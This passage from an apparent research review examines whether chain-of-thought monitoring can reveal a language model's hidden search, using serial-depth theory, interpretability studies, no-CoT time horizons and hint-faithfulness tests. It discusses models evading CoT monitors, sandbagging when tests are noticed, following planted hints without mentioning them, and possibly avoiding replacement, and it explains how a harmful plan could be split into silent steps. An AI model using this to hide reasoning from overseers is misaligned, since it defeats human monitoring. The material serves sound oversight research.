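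*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result with a simple construction. A transformer that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing the output of one gate at a time. For each new token, attention fetches the two inputs of the next gate, and the rest of the layer computes its output. Later tokens can read this output as an input, so they don't need any layers to recompute it. The paper also shows that a fixed-precision transformer without written steps can't tell whether a long enough string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

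They tested the theory by training small transformers on sequences of shuffles of five objects. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. Written steps could have helped just by giving the models more to learn from, so another set of models learned to predict the same intermediate results without feeding them back in as input. Only the models that wrote the results down and used them as input solved the task well. Modular addition, which a network can do in parallel, depended less on written steps. On that task, shallow models that had only learned to predict the intermediate results handled inputs of moderate length well, but writing the steps down still gave much better accuracy, especially on long inputs. The theory also explains an older finding that models prompted to write a row of dots before answering did no better than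 models that answered directly, since dots don't pass intermediate results back to the first layer.

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't give the largest puzzle that a particular 100-layer model can solve in its activations. They also don't show that training would find the solutions they prove possible.

### Wide searches and memorized answers

A search can be large without being deep. A four-number Countdown puzzle has 3,888 sequences of steps, but each sequence contains only three calculations. A wide enough circuit could run all 3,888 in parallel, compare each result with the target, and combine the outcomes of these comparisons in pairs over 12 rounds. The whole search would be about 20 operations deep. With six numbers, as in the television game, the depth would rise only to about 30, but the circuit would need millions of parallel branches.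 In a search like this, the longest sequence determines the necessary depth, while the number of candidates mainly affects the width.

Li and colleagues use the same idea in one of their proofs. A chain of only log n written steps adds almost nothing to what the model can compute, because a shallow circuit can try every possible chain of that length at once and keep the consistent one. A model that writes out a short search may therefore not have needed to write it.

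A network can also get around the limit by memorizing answers. Any function can be written as a table that lists the answer for every possible input, and looking up an answer takes little depth. Such a table would be impossibly large for most problems, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues restrict the size of the circuits they consider. But a trained network can store the answers to many common cases and approximate others, which Millidge called amortized optimization.

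Some planning problems probably can't be flattened in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a classic result about Markov decision processes, in which an agent chooses a series of actions with uncertain outcomes. Under widely believed assumptions, shallow circuits of reasonable size can't solve the general problem. This is good evidence that a single forward pass can't do unlimited planning, but it doesn't rule out making short plans or planning in familiar situations.

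### What a model must write down

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, base their case for monitoring chains of thought on the serial-depth argument. They compare the chain of thought to human working memory. On tasks that take enough sequential steps, a transformer has to store intermediate results in its text, which people can normally understand because the model learned from human writing.

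Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to think out loud from its propensity to do so. A model may be unable to coordinate a long cyberattack without writing out a plan. But a model that writes "Let's hack" before it tampers with a test could probably have tampered with it anyway. Both the plan and the remark are useful to someone monitoring the model, but only the plan would be hard to leave out. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on need and how much on propensity.

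Even when a model has to write out its reasoning, the text may contain only harmless-looking steps while the incriminating part stays in the activations. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also note that models could in principle give their words meanings that people can't decode.

The serial-depth argument gives us much more reason to expect to read a model's search steps than its objective. A long series of candidates, each built on the failure of the last, needs many sequential steps and so has to pass through the text. A quick evaluation of one candidate can fit in a single forward pass. The objective needs hardly any serial depth, because it can stay the same throughout the search. A model could apply the same criterion in every pass without ever stating it, even while it writes out thousands of candidates.

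### Transformers trained to search graphs

Some researchers have looked for evidence of search directly in a network's activations. Graphs are a convenient test because route-finding problems have definite answers and programmers can generate any number of them.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find routes through graphs, then worked out the method they had learned. For every point in the graph, the networks kept a set of the points reachable from it, and each layer enlarged all the sets at once by combining them, rather than following one route at a time. If point A can reach B within four steps and B can reach C within four, one more layer can connect A to C. The number of points a network can search this way grows exponentially with its number of layers.

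Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle graphs in which the shortest route between any two connected points has up to 3ᴸ steps. Seven layers would cover 2,187 steps. A network can therefore do in a few layers a search that would be a long chain of dependent steps if written out one step at a time. This is consistent with the theorems, because any fixed number of layers fails once the routes get long enough.

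A network that can represent an algorithm may not learn it. Saparov and colleagues' networks learned to search only with the right training examples and had more trouble as the graphs grew, even with more parameters or when allowed to write out their steps. Ye and colleagues found that networks learned the real algorithm from graphs within their capacity, while larger graphs led them to learn a shortcut based on how many connections each point has. When trained without the larger graphs, the networks learned the exact algorithm. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) also reports that success depends on the type of graph.

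These networks search in their activations and consider many possibilities at once, but the objective plays only a small part in the search. The network works out what is reachable from each point and then checks whether the destination is included, so it never has to rank candidates.

### Optimization inside an attention layer

A different line of research found something closer to an explicit objective. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied networks that read pairs of inputs and outputs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and then predict the output for a new input x. A standard solution is to choose weights w that minimize the squared error on the examples. If the weights start at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size η on N examples gives

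$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

A simplified attention layer can also compute the formula on the right. It adds up the earlier outputs, weighting each by how well its input matches the new one. Such a layer therefore performs one step of gradient descent without changing the network's parameters, and a stack of layers can perform several steps. The researchers found that training on regression problems produced layers that behaved very much like this. A second paper from 2023 called the result mesa-optimization.

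The process reduces squared error, so it fits a broad definition of an optimizer. But it doesn't produce candidates to choose from, and the network doesn't store the squared error as a goal it could read or replace. The error falls because of the way the layer adds up its inputs. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, regard this kind of learning as quite distinct from looking ahead in a game.

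### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner and colleagues studied the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program that normally combines the network with a separate tree search. Without the tree search, the network chooses a move in one forward pass and still plays very strongly. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each square of the board like a token in a language model.

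The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. They made a small change to each position that altered the best move, ran the network on both versions, and copied activations, one square at a time, from the changed position into the original. If the network's answer depended on a square, replacing that square's activations would make the answer worse.

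One important square was where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing this square's activations in layer 10 reduced the probability of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the unrelated squares, the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%. One attention head carries information from the second move's square back to the first move's square. Setting one value in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, had a large effect in more than 10% of the puzzles. A simple classifier could identify the second move's landing square from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

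This is strong evidence that the network uses future moves to choose its present one, but weaker evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. They also chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments and found that the network's activations contained information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, although the signal for the seventh was weak. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it had computed both. This is closer to search than the original result, because the activations contain two candidate lines and the network's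 choice depends on them.

The network makes that choice in a less orderly way than a chess program does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move the network would have played after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle or late layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the last layers then replaced bold moves, often sacrifices, with safer ones. Pushing the activations away from caution recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

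The network also has a second output that estimates who will win. Given the positions after the two moves, this output favoured the correct move in 97.0% of these puzzles, so the network could recognize the better result but didn't use that ability when choosing a move. The training objective doesn't explain the error, since a full tree search of the kind that supplied the training data also strongly favoured the correct move. An optimizer in Hubinger's strict sense would pick the candidate that scores best on its objective. This network seems to combine some real look-ahead with learned habits that sometimes override it, which resembles the messy stack of heuristics that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted.

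### Plans without a comparison of plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. A careless push can leave a box stuck against a wall, so a good player has to plan ahead. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a small network trained by reinforcement learning on levels with four boxes. Unlike a standard transformer, the network sends activations through the same three layers three times before each move and carries them over to the next, so its hidden chain of steps can grow as it plays.

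A simple classifier could predict from these activations which way the boxes would move, up to 50 steps in advance, with over 90% accuracy. Changing the activations changed the boxes' movements as intended in about half of the cases. Making the network wait six steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. The network had also learned to create such delays by walking in circles before a push it couldn't undo, and its plan changed 60% faster during these walks than at other times.

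Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues distinguish a plan, a sequence of future actions, from a search, which compares several plans and selects the best. They found a plan that controls the network's behaviour, but they found no competing plans and no values assigned to plans. They have low confidence in this negative result because the network might evaluate plans in a way their methods missed.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later worked out part of the mechanism. Certain groups of activations mark the direction in which a box will leave each square. The network extends these marks forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and negative values block paths at obstacles. The objective enters this process through the targets, but the network builds and repairs a route instead of scoring complete alternatives.

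### Planned rhymes in a language model

Chess and Sokoban networks train on one game with a clear goal. Evidence from a language model is more relevant to written chain of thought, but more limited. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. One couplet begins with a line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it".

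Before the model wrote the first word of the second line, its activations represented possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The planned word therefore shaped the words before it, even though the text contained no sign of a plan.

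Here too, candidates exist in the activations and influence what follows. The rhyme and the sense of the poem are something like an objective. But the experiment doesn't show a step at which the model scores "rabbit" against "habit", and the model may produce the stronger candidate simply because it fits the first line better. The plan also covers only one line and its final word.

Sandmann and colleagues cite other research in which language models had the right answer in a middle layer but gave a wrong one after reading false examples or to agree with the user. A model's activations can therefore contain a better candidate answer than the one the model writes. None of these experiments measures how long or difficult a problem a language model can solve in this way. Measuring that requires tests where the model has to answer without writing any reasoning.

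## What current models solve without writing anything down

A model's no-CoT capability is what it can solve without writing out any reasoning. To measure it, researchers switch off the model's reasoning mode, tell it to give only the final answer, and discard any response that contains working. For a learned optimizer, this capability is a rough bound on how much search could happen before the first word appears.

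The bound could be too low, either because a better prompt would bring out more ability than the test found or because the model did badly on purpose. It also covers only one stretch of unwritten reasoning. A model writing a long response gets another stretch with every token, and each can build on the text so far.

### From test scores to minutes

A score of 45% means little unless one knows how hard the problems were. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, deals with this by recording how long each task takes a skilled person and fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. In its simplest form the chance of solving a task that takes a person t minutes is

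$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The number h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The number β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, a model whose horizon is 3.5 minutes would solve 80% of the problems that take a person 53 seconds and 20% of those that take 14 minutes.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applied this method to answers given without chain of thought in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (December 2025), using mostly easy competition math problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every nine months.

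Greenblatt got the human solving times for these problems by asking Opus 4.5, with its reasoning switched on, to estimate how long a typical participant in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination would need. He thought the estimates were roughly reasonable but would have preferred measured times. If every estimate were twice the actual time, the true horizon would be 1.75 minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same.

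The time a person needs to solve a problem is also an imprecise measure of the serial depth a network needs. A three-minute problem may consist of eight separate cases, which a network can check in parallel, or eight dependent steps, which need far more layers.

### Questions that chain facts together

Multi-hop questions come closer to measuring how many dependent steps a model can do. One of Greenblatt's questions is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 before it can look up element 86, which is radon. A model can therefore know both facts and still fail to combine them in one pass.

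A model could also get such a question right by luck or because the training data happened to link Tesla with radon. Greenblatt built his set to make that unlikely. His results from December 2025 show a clear rise:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four hops every model was at or near chance. Opus 4 also beat the newer Opus 4.5, so newer models are not always better at this.

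Three lookups in a row are a short chain compared with the thousands of tokens that DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote for one exam problem, but they are enough for many decisions. For example, "This request matches a pattern, the pattern means a test, and in a test I should do X" takes about three steps.

### Dots, counting and repeated questions

A model that isn't allowed to reason in words might still benefit from producing more tokens, even meaningless ones. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by training small transformers on puzzles such as deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. When the transformers produced a row of dots before answering, they solved versions of the puzzles that they failed when answering immediately. They learned to use the dots only with dense, specific supervision.

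Dots can help because each one adds a position where the model runs all its layers. Different positions can test different triples, and the last position can collect the results. Dots don't carry results back to the first layer, so they let the model test more candidates in parallel but don't let it perform more steps in sequence.

By late 2025, large models had learned this ability without being deliberately trained for it. In another post that December, Greenblatt reported that Opus 4.5's score on his competition problems rose from 45% to 51% when he put a string of counting numbers between the problem and the answer. Repeating the problem several times produced the same gain and worked more reliably on weaker models. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the earliest model to benefit measurably.

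Repeating the problem probably helps in its own right. The model processes the first words of a problem before it has seen the question at the end. On the second reading, it can use the whole problem to interpret every word.

The gain of six percentage points is modest, but it complicates reading a model's text for signs of search, because parts of a long, bland response might have the same effect as the counting numbers.

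### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the longest reported no-CoT horizon. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it on mathematics, and OpenAI included the result in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) interprets the result as a horizon of about 30 minutes, by far the longest of any GPT model. The commentary's author would have expected five to nine minutes based on Astra's general abilities alone.

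Greenblatt's trend gives a similar expectation. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so one doubling by September 2026 would mean about 7 minutes. This comparison is loose because AISI and Greenblatt may have used different problems or human times, but those differences would have to be large to explain a factor of four.

Contamination could explain the result. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. This matters more here than in most tests because a remembered answer needs no reasoning and looks exactly like one the model worked out silently. AISI also had little time for the evaluation, and outsiders can't easily repeat it because OpenAI doesn't offer the no-reasoning mode to the public.

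*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) cites other testers of Astra, including Subramani for strong results on multi-hop questions and Nanda for complex problems that it solved with no chain of thought. These results make it more likely that the horizon really increased, but they don't settle whether it is 30 minutes or 10.

### OpenAI's study of what changes monitorability

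In November 2026 OpenAI published its own account of the trend, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). The paper examined pretraining (the imitation stage that produces the base model), architecture, reinforcement learning, and training data written by other models. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

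Pachocki and colleagues tracked two proxies for monitorability: no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, which is a model's ability to reshape its written reasoning. OpenAI worries that a model could use this ability when it knows someone is monitoring it. Better base models and some architectural changes raised no-CoT capability, and reinforcement learning and model-generated data could raise CoT controllability. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale toward more intelligent systems.

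They call both proxies imperfect. Inc. Russia reports two of their reasons, both about controllability. A model's ability to change its chain of thought does not prove that it intends to deceive, and in some trials the models with more control were no better at getting past a monitor.

No-CoT capability has a similar weakness. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, just as people who can add 38 and 47 in their heads might still write down the sum. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the test measures how far the need to think out loud has shrunk, but models could still have the propensity to do so.

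There are signs that models' propensity to write out their reasoning is shrinking too. *Astra is hard to monitor* notes that Astra uses fewer reasoning tokens than its predecessor, and *Monitoring Monitorability*, a conference paper that tested many models, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. Companies also have a financial reason to prefer shorter reasoning. Earlier OpenAI research, as Inc. Russia describes it, found that a smaller model with long written reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which a company answering millions of requests has to pay for.

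The study's finding on architecture also bears on a dispute about Astra. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the model's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to changes in its architecture. Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether this or the jump in intelligence explains the drop. The study doesn't contradict Korbak outright, since an architectural change can improve models' ability to solve problems without writing anything down and still account for little of the drop in one model.

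### Why better prediction means more silent work

The study measures the quality of a base model by its perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. For a text of N tokens,

$$\log \text{perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, then 0.9, then 0.2. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.11 and 1.61, which average 0.80. The perplexity is e to the power 0.80, or 2.2, so the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

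OpenAI published such figures for its models in autumn 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that they come from a fixed snapshot of company code that the models had not trained on. The last column below gives the typical probability of the correct token for each value, assuming natural logarithms.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
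|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| The range OpenAI expects next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The OpenAI values appear in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Microsoft's value appears in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger thezvi, who notes that Microsoft used OpenAI's test set and divided text into tokens the same way. Figures from different companies are hard to compare when the test set or the tokenization differs.

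The steps look small, but they probably matter for silent reasoning, because during pretraining the model gets one forward pass to predict each token and can't write notes first. Suppose a code file contains a test that the function `total`, given 3, 8 and 5, returns 16. To give "16" a high probability, the model has to add the numbers in its activations. Mathematical texts skip steps and stories leave out motives, so to predict them better the model has to infer what is missing without writing anything down. Perplexity in effect averages the results of a huge number of tiny no-CoT tests, most of them trivial.

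draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post of December 5, collected the evidence for this link. It argues that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with the no-CoT capability of the finished models, and that improving one consistently improves the other. The post asks all leading developers to publish their no-CoT time horizons next to their perplexities, which OpenAI has done.

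The correlation is easier to accept than the causal claim, since newer models tend to be better at everything. thezvi raises the same doubt about OpenAI's suggestion that lower perplexity led to the mathematical results. Model size is another confounder. In a study of 35 open-weight models, the no-CoT horizon doubled with 4.2 times as many parameters or 1.3 times as many layers. The layer figure is what we would expect from the argument from serial depth. But larger models usually have more layers and lower perplexity as well, so we can't determine from the fit which of the three lengthens the horizon.

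Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 would help test whether perplexity drives the ability to solve problems without writing anything down. thezvi points out that the two models have nearly the same perplexity, although they are almost three years apart. If perplexity drives this ability, GPT-5.2 should be only slightly better than GPT-4 when it has to answer immediately. A large difference would mean that later training contributes a good deal. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the curve's shape is partly due to how the results were measured.

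### Which plans would still need words

Models can do much longer tasks silently than they used to, but they can do far longer ones when they reason in words. On a rough reading of the measurements that include the 35 open-weight models, the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-5.5 is seven or eight doublings longer with unlimited reasoning than without it, a factor of 128 to 256. At that ratio, a model that could silently do three minutes' worth of human work could do 6 to 13 hours' worth with unlimited reasoning.

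If Astra's 30 minutes is right, the gap has narrowed. That figure is three to six times the expected five to nine minutes, which would shrink the gap by about two doublings if the horizon with reasoning stayed on trend.

Plans that a model can't work out without writing, such as a long cyberattack, would still have to pass through the text. OpenAI's tests of Astra support this for now. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as reporting that when a task requires reasoning, Astra doesn't seem able to hide that reasoning inside ordinary text. Astra could solve extra mathematics problems while doing another task, but a monitor that saw everything it wrote and did caught this every time. The monitor had been told to look for irrelevant mathematics, which made its job easier than it would be in practice.

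Models don't need to write out their reasoning to make short decisions. A model could probably notice that a task looks like a test, deliberately give a worse answer, or choose the less helpful of two known options with well under a few minutes' worth of silent thought. OpenAI concludes that the risk of a model evading its monitors may be largely limited to misbehaviour that doesn't need a chain of thought.

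*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this limit is less reassuring than it seems. A model could work out a harmful plan far longer than the no-CoT horizon by writing down only the harmless steps, provided that each incriminating step fits within that horizon.

Reliability limits how many silent steps a model could chain together. At its 50% horizon a model fails half the time, so a plan with five such steps in a row would succeed about 3% of the time if one failure ruined it. If the steps were short enough for the model to succeed at each one 80% of the time, the plan would work about a third of the time. A model that checked its steps in writing would do better, but it would also leave more text to read.

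OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

### Silent mathematics and silent goals

None of these tests shows a model silently pursuing an objective of its own, because competition problems and Countdown puzzles state the goal in the prompt. A correct answer doesn't prove that the model searched silently either, since it may have learned in training to map such problems directly to solutions, which Millidge calls amortized optimization. No-CoT performance indicates how much optimization a model might be able to do without writing it down, but doesn't establish that it does any.

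Developers' usual evidence about a model's behaviour only partly reveals its objective, because the same action can serve different objectives. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of this evidence: fixed tests for known failures, observation of models in real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Tests also change behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. OpenAI expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested, but models that often reasoned about the test respected warnings more in real use than in comparable test cases.

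Stronger evidence would come from choices a model makes without writing anything down, when its assigned task favours one option and a suspected objective of its own favours another. For example, researchers who suspect that a model has an objective of avoiding replacement could test it in many unfamiliar settings where avoiding replacement requires a different action each time and sometimes lowers its score. A habit learned in training would produce similar actions in similar-looking settings. If the model's actions varied but consistently led to it avoiding replacement, an unwritten objective would be the better explanation.

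Even then, the objective might only be observers' summary of a large set of heuristics. To show that it exists inside the model, researchers would have to find it in the activations, change it, and see the model apply the same skill to a different goal.

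## Whether the written reasoning is the computation or a report of it

Tests without chain of thought show what a model can do when it writes nothing, but not what the text contributes when it does write. A model might solve a Countdown puzzle in its first forward pass and then write ten lines that look like a search for the answer. Those lines would reveal little about how the model found the answer. But if later steps depend on the lines, they are part of the search.

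Written reasoning is faithful to the extent that it matches the computation that produced the answer. Researchers have no complete record of that computation to compare the text with, so they usually change the text or the prompt and see what happens to the answer.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

The standard tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). Applied to the solution 8 × 9 = 72, 5 × 2 = 10, 72 − 10 = 62, they would look like this:

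| Test | Change to the text | Sign that the written steps matter |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Stop after "8 × 9 = 72" and ask for the answer | The model can't finish the puzzle |
| Added mistake | Write "8 × 9 = 74" and let the model continue | Later steps use 74 |
| Filler | Replace the later steps with "(...)" | The answer changes |
| Paraphrase | Write "eight times nine makes seventy-two" | The answer stays the same |

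The paraphrase test checks whether a model's exact choice of words holds information that people can't see, which rewording would destroy. Lanham and colleagues reworded longer and longer stretches of the reasoning and let the model continue from there. On most tasks, the model reached its original answer more often as the reworded stretch grew. If it had relied on hidden information, it would have had to start over each time, however much reworded text it had. The ordinary meaning of the text was apparently enough for these models to reach their answers.

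The other tests gave less reassuring results. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that models needed relatively little of their reasoning to reach the same answer as with all of it. Corrupting the reasoning changed a model's answer much more often when the model had to split the question into smaller ones.

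An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, though, because a model can reach the original answer either by ignoring a planted mistake or by correcting it. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026) corrupt one step and delete everything after it, so the model can't correct the mistake in later text, but it could still do so in its activations.

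The tests also undercount evaluation. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) counts the reasoning after a step as unfaithful if replacing it all with filler leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose a model has found 8 × 9 − 5 × 2 and then writes "That is 62, and each number appears once." Deleting this check changes nothing because the solution is correct, but the same check would have changed the answer if the solution had been wrong. To find out whether a model's written checks affect its answers, researchers have to delete them from failed attempts too.

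### Planted hints

Another kind of test changes the prompt and lets the model write its own reasoning. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, according to the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. The feature affected the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned it.

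Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). A model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint, then again with a hint that points to a different option. If it switches to that option, its reasoning should mention the hint. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion, an answer key in the question's metadata and grading code that accepts only one option. When the models followed a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

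In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged hints at rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). They did so least often when the hints appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%) or to a user's opinion (53.9%).

These percentages are less solid than they look. A model may switch to the hinted option by chance. METR, the evaluation nonprofit, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 hard science questions twice, without any hints. Of the 52 it got wrong the first time, it got 16 right the second time. Had a hint pointed to the right answer, a test could have counted these 16 as unacknowledged uses of it. If a model picks an option with probability p without the hint and q with it, the hint accounts for at least

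$$\frac{q-p}{q}$$

of the times the model picks that option. With p = 20% and q = 50%, that is 60%, but nobody can tell which 60%.

Measured faithfulness also depends on which person or model judges the reasoning. Redwood Research repeated Chen and colleagues' test on thirty models in 2026 and couldn't reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 results. R1 followed wrong hints far less often than the original paper had reported, and Claude Opus 4.8, as judge, rated its reasoning much more faithful. When the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts, the faithfulness figure came close to the published one. Without correct labels, we can't tell which judge was right.

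Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that leaving out a hint doesn't make reasoning unfaithful, because a network's internal computation may not translate into a neat series of sentences. Any readable account has to leave something out. This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning false, but it doesn't help a supervisor who needs to know about the hint.

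Some newer results are worrying even with these doubts. Anthropic had stated in its system cards that recent Claude models hardly used such hints anymore, but Redwood Research found that all the Claude models it tested still followed them. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most other models and rarely mentioned them. OpenAI releases only summaries of these models' reasoning, which may have left out some mentions. The post's author had an AI system run the experiments and is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

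### Reasoning that the answer needs

A model can understand a hint such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)" in one forward pass, so it doesn't need to write anything about it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a test around this point in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), which distinguishes reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that justifies an answer it could have reached anyway.

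Arav Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, summarizes an earlier experiment and repeats it on other models. In the original experiment, Gemini models answered difficult science questions with no hint, a simple hint or a hint that took calculation to decode. The models often followed simple hints without saying so. They chose the options indicated by complex hints hardly more often than they would have by chance, and when they did follow a complex hint, they worked it out openly in the text.

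One of Dhoot's own complex hints gives the correct answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, and their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C. Dhoot tested 11 models from six families on questions they could usually answer correctly. With simple hints, models silently followed the hint at rates 3 to 38 percentage points above the no-hint baseline. The gap was smallest for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b and largest for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest gap was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B.

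This fits the serial-depth argument, but a model might ignore a complex hint because decoding it takes too much work, rather than because it couldn't hide the decoding. Dhoot points out that the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

METR avoided this problem in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by making sure the models used the clues. It chose mathematics problems that a model had failed in ten out of ten attempts and whose answers were whole numbers, so that guessing was very unlikely to work. It then added a clue to the answer and forcefully instructed the model to use it. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue. Without such instructions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time.

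METR wrote 131 clues, from plain statements of the answer to small puzzles hidden in emails and code. For each clue, METR measured the probability a model gave to the right reading when the model had to respond immediately. If that probability was 1% or less, METR classed the clue as requiring chain of thought. Three kinds of clue came from Anthropic's tests, and every model could read these immediately with at least 99% confidence.

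METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. In 21,272 runs with clues that required chain of thought, it found only three in which a model may have both hidden its steps and failed to mention the clue, and it suspects that even these may be labelling errors. The models were much less open about using easy clues.

A second language model monitored the first. It read the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and judged whether the first model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the solutions that didn't use one. It did almost as well on the easy clues, which shows that reasoning can reveal that a model used a clue without describing how it did so. Because of the false alarms, only about one alarm in 39 would be correct if one run in 1,000 used a clue.

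How much a model needs written reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. In a second experiment, Dhoot measured each model's accuracy at decoding a hint with written reasoning and subtracted its accuracy when it had to answer immediately. Most models needed written reasoning to decode hints based on multiplying large numbers, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could decode them directly. Adding digits to the numbers made little difference. One likely reason is that these hints ask only for the remainder after division by 4, which depends on the last two digits of each number, so longer numbers may not require more steps. For 4657 × 3286, a model only needs to multiply the remainders of 57 and 86, which are 1 and 2.

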